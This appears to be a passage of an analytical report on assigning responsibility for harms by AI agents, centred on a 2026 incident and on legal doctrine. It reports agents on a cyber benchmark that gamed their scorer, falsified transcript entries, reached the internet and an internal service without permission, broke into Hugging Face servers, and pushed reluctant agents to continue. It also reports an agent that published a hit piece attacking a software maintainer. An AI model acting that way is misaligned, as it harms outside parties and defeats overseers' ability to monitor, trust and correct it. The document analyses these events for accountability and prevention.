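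*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

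The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first evening.

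According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July started an investigation, and the next day OpenAI found evidence linking the agents to the break-in.

If the agents had known how OpenAI scored them, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone, because they could have cheated without it. Their false belief therefore affected the outcome, but nobody was at fault for not correcting it. An investigator who looks only for changes that would have prevented the harm will find some that have nothing to do with blame.

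### The coordinator and the agents that joined

An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] looks like a ringleader (the brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI redacted). It organised several large projects for fooling the scorer, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

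However, PHASEONE[big] was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Its share of assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when the attack escalated. A different agent had suggested looking for Hugging Face passwords. Another found some, and later found the first way to extract data from the servers. A fourth agent ran the first commands there and then directed many of the others.

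Removing any one of these agents might have changed little. Others were already working on ways to fool the scorer when PHASEONE[big] arrived, and a smaller message board had existed for about five hours before the main one. Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Only 25 had an assignment among their reasons, while 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. PHASEONE[big] may therefore fail the but-for test. Its degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition would probably be small too, since many other agents would have to be absent before its contribution became decisive.

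The agents that joined often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but went ahead, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it judged that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed. A few refused outright, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no user to tell.

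These refusals are consistent with Porter and colleagues' view that an AI system cannot be blameworthy because it cannot choose to act otherwise. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single research model, so some copies of that model probably joined while others refused. If so, a copy's behaviour depended on chance and on what it had read, which is less than a real choice. The refusals are better evidence of what people could have done. If some copies objected without encouragement, more might have raised the alarm had people given them a clear way to report the problem.

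The number of parties is also unclear. An analyst could count 700 agents, one model with 700 copies, or the whole board as a single group agent in List's sense, because it has shared projects and vetoes. In each case, the agents cannot pay for the damage, so attention turns to the people who trained and ran them.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's report gives the following sequence of warnings and decisions:

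- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4 and 5 July:** heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal software service. Responders found that someone had taken control of it at administrator level.
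- **5 and 6 July:** the security team rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents had a new board the next day.

By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate with one another, reach the internet and take over an internal service. Nobody could have predicted then that the agents would attack Hugging Face, but Thompson's standard, that officials should expect common kinds of fault, seems to apply. It is difficult to apply to anyone in particular, because the people who had seen the message board in May and June were apparently not the people who handled the outage in July.

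OpenAI refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" without naming anyone or explaining the reasons for the advice of 27 June. An outsider therefore can't tell whether that advice was careless or sensible given what the staff could see that day. Thompson made the same complaint about the September 11 commission's phrase "information was not shared".

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ in wording. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary post says they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that somebody fell short of a standard, not only that an earlier response was possible.

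OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not use it on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is useful evidence, but an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff had received an alert and let the run continue. The same problem arises in the overdose case, where the dosing agent raised no flag and the pharmacist would have ignored one.

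One of OpenAI's reforms addresses the human side of this problem. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The workers Lee and colleagues interviewed felt they had to justify overruling a system but not following it. OpenAI's new rule requires responders to justify letting a run continue, but not stopping it.

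### Training, the benchmark and the leaked passwords

OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents became more likely to probe off-limits systems. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, also increased.

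This training plausibly contributed to the attack, but the size of the effect is unknown because OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a similar model that never received such rewards. It is also unclear how much the trainers knew at the time, because OpenAI found many of these patterns only when it went back over old records. OpenAI describes this kind of cheating as a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively, so the people in charge of training had good reason to look for it, and ignorance excuses them only partly.

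ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. These targets were included by accident, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Some of the 198 may be possible but very difficult, but the figures strongly suggest that agents looked for other ways to pass because they had been given impossible tasks.

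Even so, the benchmark's makers deserve little blame for the attack. An examiner who sets an impossible question makes cheating more likely, but is not usually at fault if a student breaks into an office to find the answer. OpenAI also had its own results showing that no model had solved these tasks, and it decided how long the agents could keep trying. In its tests, agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board.

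The exposure of Hugging Face passwords may pass the but-for test, even though the coordinator does not. Without the passwords, the attack might have failed, because the agents had tried to open their own accounts and OpenAI has seen no evidence that they succeeded. But the passwords only opened ordinary user accounts. The agents reached the servers through previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Leaking a password is a common kind of carelessness, and people who do it would normally expect to lose control of an account, not to help hundreds of agents get into a company's servers.

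### Six days on site

OpenAI first invited the outside investigators for two days and then asked them back twice. Their findings changed a great deal as they received more data.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, because the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
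| 5–6 August | About 285 | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who coordinated the projects, in what order things happened, and that agents had falsified some records |

Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues, working from about 285 transcripts, thought that "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a project. They then learned that it was the name of an agent, the most prominent coordinator. A report based on the earlier data could have been accurate about every message it quoted and still have left out one of the main parties.

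To check the final set of records, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more. From this they estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Other investigations could usefully copy this check, although it cannot detect messages that agents sent elsewhere.

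At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained entries that the agents had falsified. All were small tests and easy to recognise, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But the first search for deception had missed them, and subtler changes would be harder to find. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use different logs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

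The larger weakness is that agents did most of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of word fragments, far too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts, and another overlooked much of the data for a chart. The analyzing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

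GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also did not have time to carefully check its classifications, which the figures for why agents joined depend on. These transcripts are far longer than even the long traces in Who&When, where the recent models that Zheng and colleagues tested usually named the wrong step.

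The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents had both aims, so the accounts differ in emphasis. This hardly affects blame, since both are ways of cheating, but it could affect prevention, because keeping solutions out of reach would not deter an agent that wants to know how it will be scored.

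Nobody has rerun the attack with one party removed. OpenAI cut off access to the research model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not use it. OpenAI did test models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but it compares average behaviour and does not establish what would have happened in July.

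### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period to be examined. It ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Six questions covered the models, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed, and it was the only question about a contributing cause.

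The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the training of the models, and OpenAI's own investigation. The independent record therefore describes the agents in detail but contains almost nothing about people. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings and the decision to restart. Much of that account is unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it, but no outsider has confirmed that it is complete.

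OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Public criticism began before either report came out. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, including how the system had rationalised its behaviour. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' openness. After the August reports, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.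 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the warnings that OpenAI had failed to act on. The security specialists in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI had left open what standards and governance the industry should adopt.

These critics focused more on OpenAI's conduct and disclosures than on the terms of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues raise a problem with those terms. They knew that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

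### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The February case involved few parties, and the harmful act was public from the start. According to Willison (2026), Shambaugh rejected the agent's code, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, and at first nobody knew who owned it.

Shambaugh wrote *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* while the agent's owner was unknown, and considered two explanations for the attack. A person might have told the agent to write it or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent might have acted unprompted, guided by a file that described its personality and that it could edit. Shambaugh thought the distinction hardly mattered for future victims, since either way one person could now harass thousands of people without being traceable. It matters much more for blame,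 because ordering an attack on someone is worse than supervising an agent badly.

The news site Ars Technica soon published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. That fits the experimental evidence that blame depends on how people first hear a story.

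The owner later came forward anonymously. Another post in the series, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the owner's statement. The owner described the agent as a kind of social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the owner's messages to the agent were a few words long. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the owner told it "you should act more professional" and left it running for another six days.

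The owner also published the personality file. It described the agent as a programming god and included the line "Don't stand down", but it contained no instruction to harm anyone. The owner did not know when that line was added, so either the owner or the agent might have written it.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had pretended to be an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and it researched and published long posts faster than a person could, which supports the first explanation. But the owner had an obvious motive to play down their own involvement and could have invented the file. Shambaugh also had no logs of the agent's activity outside the programming site GitHub. The percentages are the victim's careful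 personal judgment, and no one can check them.

Someone is responsible under all three explanations. Even if the owner's statement is entirely true, the owner was at least negligent to tell an agent with a combative personality to answer critics without asking, and to keep it running after it had attacked someone. Köbis and colleagues found that people who delegate through vague instructions get more dishonest results, and "you respond" is a very vague instruction. But the case lacks accountability. Although the owner has given some account of what happened, an anonymous person can't be questioned, and Shambaugh would have to identify the owner before he could make any legal claim.

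The owner's messages to the agent and the earlier versions of the personality file would probably be enough to choose between the explanations. No AI company could supply a complete record, because the owner switched between models from several providers so that none of them would see everything.

### How often, and in what shares

A single case can prove that something is possible. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably assume that agents with separate tasks will stay separate, or that an agent with reservations will act on them when another agent tells it to proceed.

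These incidents do not establish how often agents behave this way. About 1,200 of at least 20,000 agents used the board, which is at most 6 per cent, but more than 90 per cent of those already on it when the attack began soon took part. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, since these agents had hopeless tasks, unusually large budgets and reduced safeguards. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May, and there are similar reports about other companies' agents, but nobody has counted the runs in which this did not happen. Other cases may also have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

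Dividing responsibility is even harder. At least six parties may share responsibility for the July attack: the coordinator, the agents that joined, the staff who ran the evaluations, the people who trained the models, the benchmark's makers, and those who exposed passwords. Calculating an exact Shapley value would require knowing whether the attack would have happened under each of the 64 combinations of their failures. The record covers only the combination that occurred, and OpenAI's tests give only a rough idea of a few others. The matplotlib case has far fewer combinations, but the answer still depends on a few private messages that only the owner can produce.

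## How courts and statutes divide liability

Courts have to rule on such cases even when the evidence is incomplete. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant wins by showing that their account is more likely true than not. Most injury claims fall under tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs seek compensation. The family in the overdose case could sue the hospital and both developers on several grounds, but each ground is harder to use when agents from different companies combine during a task.

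### Grounds for a claim

In a negligence claim, the family must prove that a defendant owed the child a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The claim is easiest to prove against the hospital if its managers knew that pharmacists ignored flags, or if it connected two agents without testing them together. The planning agent's developer could be negligent for letting its agent send a weight with no unit. The claim against that developer would be weaker if the planning agent had itself chosen the dosing agent during the task, because the developer would then have needed to guard against the behavior of an agent it had never heard of. Courts have had little chance to decide how much care that requires.

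The but-for test would clear the dosing agent's developer, because the pharmacist would have ignored a flag even if the agent had raised one. Courts have faced this problem in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house, and many ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test leaves juries a lot of discretion.

Product liability can apply even to a careful manufacturer if its product was defective. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Where it counts as one, the component-parts rule generally makes a company that supplies a sound part liable only if it took a substantial role in fitting the part into the finished product and the combination was defective. Each developer could therefore argue that its own agent was sound and only the combination was defective. The hospital put the two agents together, but American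 courts usually treat hospitals as service providers and don't apply strict product liability to them.

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that the component-parts rule presupposes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. If an orchestrating agent picks its subagents during a task, a court would have to decide whether the agent's developer "assembled" a product from parts the developer never specified.

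Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. The hospital would therefore pay for the pharmacist's negligence even if its managers had done nothing wrong. The rule is harder to apply to software because, as Better Markets explains, an agent in law is a person or entity with a duty to act in the principal's interest, and an AI system has no legal duties. Employers regularly pay for careless acts that they never authorised, so Srinivasan overstates the requirement in saying that the claimant must identify a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, which is difficult once a task has passed through several companies. It is less clear whose agent a subagent is. The dosing agent worked on the hospital's task, took instructions from one company's software and ran on another's. For a human worker, courts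 look mainly at who had the right to control the work, but here the hospital and both companies had some control.

When several wrongs combine into one harm that nobody can sensibly split, courts can hold each wrongdoer liable for it. Srinivasan argues that without a record of each handoff, a claimant has almost no chance of proving which agent caused the harm. The claimant in *Summers v. Tice* (1948) had a similar problem. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards him, and he was hit in the eye but could not prove whose shot it was. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot, and held both liable because neither could. A family without logs could ask for the same treatment. But both hunters were in court and had been careless, whereas a delegation chain may include a company the family cannot identify and others that did nothing wrong.

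### When one company cannot pay

Suppose the overdose causes $600,000 of damage and a court divides liability by the Shapley shares calculated earlier, although courts don't use that formula. The planning agent's developer is responsible for 2/3, the dosing agent's developer for 1/6 and the pharmacist for 1/6. The hospital pays the pharmacist's share as the employer. The planning agent's developer is insolvent and uninsured.

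Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the family recovers $200,000. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the full $600,000, and the family can collect it all from whichever one has the money. That defendant can then claim contributions from the others. In the table, the two solvent defendants are assumed to split the missing $400,000 equally because their own shares are equal.

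| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent's developer pays | $0 | $0 |
| Dosing agent's developer pays | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital pays | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Family recovers | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Loss left with the family | $400,000 | $0 |

In practice, insurers would pay much of this. The family's health insurer might cover part of the $400,000 under several liability, and the defendants' liability insurers would probably cover most of the $600,000 under joint and several liability.

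Many American states mix the two rules. California generally applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. If the damages were $450,000 for medical bills and $150,000 for pain and suffering, the family would recover $450,000 + 1/3 × $150,000 = $500,000.

Under joint and several liability, the exact shares matter less to the family, but whether a defendant has a small share or none matters a great deal to the defendants. If the pharmacist's share is 1/6, the family could demand the full $600,000 from the hospital. In the longer causal model, however, the pharmacist's habit did not cause the overdose. If a court agreed and found no other fault at the hospital, the hospital would owe nothing and the dosing agent's developer would owe the full amount.

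Defendants object that under joint and several liability, a company with a minor role may have to pay an insolvent company's share. Under several liability, the injured child, who had no role at all, bears that loss. Several liability also lets a developer avoid paying by selling a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Joint and several liability gives a hospital good reason to check that its suppliers are insured, because it may have to cover their shares.

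### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a death between a driver, George McGee, and Tesla, the maker of Autopilot, the driver-assistance system he was using. The crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that his car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

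In *Benavides*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. He admitted that he was distracted, and his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's control of the speed. Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. But the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, and the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

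According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and that its methods for keeping drivers attentive were inadequate. Both arguments assume that a manufacturer should expect some users to stop paying attention. The family in the overdose case could make a similar argument about a safeguard that depended on a pharmacist reading large numbers of flags.

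The jury found that the defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The verdict totalled $329 million, according to Expert Institute. Of this, $129 million was compensation, and Tesla owed its 33 per cent share, or about $42.6 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct, and Tesla owed all of it. Tesla therefore owed about 74 per cent of the total, although it bore only a third of the fault. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, Fortune (2025) reported.

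Judge Beth Bloom's refusal to overturn the verdict became public in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million.

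The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and notes that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weak because whether Tesla's conduct deserved punishment depends on what it knew and what it did about it, and a percentage of fault cannot establish either.

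### Companies that delegate decisions to software

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a much smaller loss. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

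Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, as the AI vendor TinyFish recounts. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of it against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

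The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved one company and one chatbot. Its reasoning would still help the family sue the hospital, because patients have no more reason than airline customers to check which software produced an answer. It would not help the hospital recover the money from a developer.

*Mobley v. Workday*, which is still pending, concerns whether the supplier of the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

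Federal discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as an agent because, on Mobley's account, employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. If a supplier in that role could not be an agent, employers could hand decisions to a company that the law did not reach. She distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a tool that merely applies an employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

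No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. If Mobley wins, both an employer and its supplier could be liable for the same rejection. The reasoning in the case might not extend to the overdose, because it depends on how discrimination laws define an employer. It also treats Workday, a company, as the agent, so it doesn't settle whether software can be one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

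On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

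The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. That law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or many people. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, since the July attack mainly affected one company. But the state argues that the same practices endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet, and it alleges similar attacks on other databases and websites.

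California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each person who was misled could make the total far higher. Either way, the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more than the penalties.

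OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also cited OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. His first point may help the state, because a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable. American courts have also long held that a common practice can be careless. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most other tugs had none either.

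The state does not have to establish which of the 700 agents did what. Its case starts from the company's decision to run the tests, as in the philosophical argument for tracing responsibility back to people. The state has not named any employees as defendants, so a win would not establish who misjudged the warnings in June and July. By contrast, in a separate suit over harm to Floridians, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

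The suit could also produce evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including records about staff decisions and training that the outside investigators' terms of reference excluded.

### New rules in California and Europe

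California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) sees the statute as part of a wider trend towards holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable. The statute prevents a company from using Matthias's argument as a complete defence but leaves other defences available. For example, the planning agent's developer could not blame its agent's independence for the lost unit, though it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its agent did not cause it, or that the other defendants were more at fault.

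Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact. The wording seems to deny it to all of them, since each developed or used AI. Her stronger point is that the law provides no way to divide the damages among them.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further and explicitly covers software. A court assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The second factor fits the overdose well, because a developer whose agent accepts weights from other companies' software should expect some to arrive without units.

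The family would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the family still faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

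The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. If both developers are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the child in the example above could recover the full loss from the dosing agent's developer. A developer cannot reduce what it owes the child by showing that someone else, such as the pharmacist, was also at fault. How the developers then split the cost depends largely on national law and their contracts.

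The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Mobley. Only individuals can claim, and only over products on the market, so Hugging Face could not have used it to claim over an experimental model. It makes manufacturers and some importers and sellers liable, but not a hospital that only uses the software.

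The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims, including against organisations that use AI. If a victim proved that such an organisation had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such rules, including for harm that occurs during testing. For now, a claim against the hospital would depend on each country's law.

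### Why liability and responsibility can differ

A payment is poor evidence of responsibility. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused. If it had accepted, there would have been no verdict about Autopilot's design. Most companies in similar positions settle, and a settlement may reflect the cost of a trial, fear of bad publicity or an insurer's preference as much as the facts. Lawyers also tend to sue defendants who can pay. If the planning agent's developer were known to be bankrupt, the family might sue only the hospital, and the public record would barely mention the company with the largest share of responsibility.

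A judgment can also depend on who has the evidence. In much of the United States, a developer might win because the family had no logs, while under the EU directive it might lose because it failed to disclose them. The agent would have behaved the same way in both cases, so neither judgment would be good evidence of whether the agent caused the overdose.

A jury's specific findings are more informative than the damages it awards. The *Benavides* jury found that a defect in Autopilot was a legal cause of the crash, after Tesla had a full opportunity to dispute it. That finding is stronger evidence than a company's own report or a reader's impression of a trace. The 67–33 split is less informative because jurors combine causation and fault into a single number and don't have to explain how.

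### Whether tort law needs more than adjustment

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law can handle AI agents with targeted changes. For example, courts already have ways to deal with uncertain causation, because in medical malpractice cases they often have to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, because manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, while a design defect claim often requires proof that a reasonable alternative design existed.

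Srinivasan replies that current rules assume a single agent whose developer and user are known. When an agent recruits other companies' agents by itself, no person has chosen the combination, and the hospital may not even know which agents took part. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a malpractice patient usually knows who gave the treatment, even if not whether it caused the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the underlying models. In the overdose case, both agents might run on a third company's model. The family would then have to show that the model itself was at fault, not just the way the two developers had used it.

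The best answer for Herbosch's side is that somebody decided to let the agent recruit others. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. On that view, the hospital could be negligent for using an agent that passed prescriptions to unknown software, and the family would always have at least one defendant. This works well for a hospital, which can be identified and is insured, but badly for the anonymous owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, whom no doctrine can bring to court. It could also make a small business liable for faults that only a distant developer could have prevented.

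The two sides are closer than they appear. Herbosch accepts that AI poses distinct problems in highly complex systems, and a chain of agents from several companies is surely one of those. Srinivasan's proposed rules for dividing damages are mostly familiar: joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would give a reasonable result in the overdose case, where the orchestrating agent lost the unit. If the dosing agent had instead received "44 pounds" and misread it, the presumption would hold the wrong company responsible, and that company would need a record of the handoff to clear itself.

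## What records and tests a full assessment would need

A developer can use the record of a handoff to clear itself of responsibility only if someone kept that record. An assessment of the overdose would also need more than records, and the tools for answering some of its questions are much more developed than the tools for others.

| Question | What would answer it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
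| Who did what? | An identity for each agent and a record of each handoff | Prototypes and draft conventions |
| What made the difference? | Reruns with one or more things changed | Research methods that seldom check the copy against the original |
| Who could have acted? | Planted errors that test the people who approve | Simple to build, if an organisation wants to know |
| Who should answer for it? | Agreed duties, and investigators with access | Mostly voluntary guidance |

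### Knowing which agent acted

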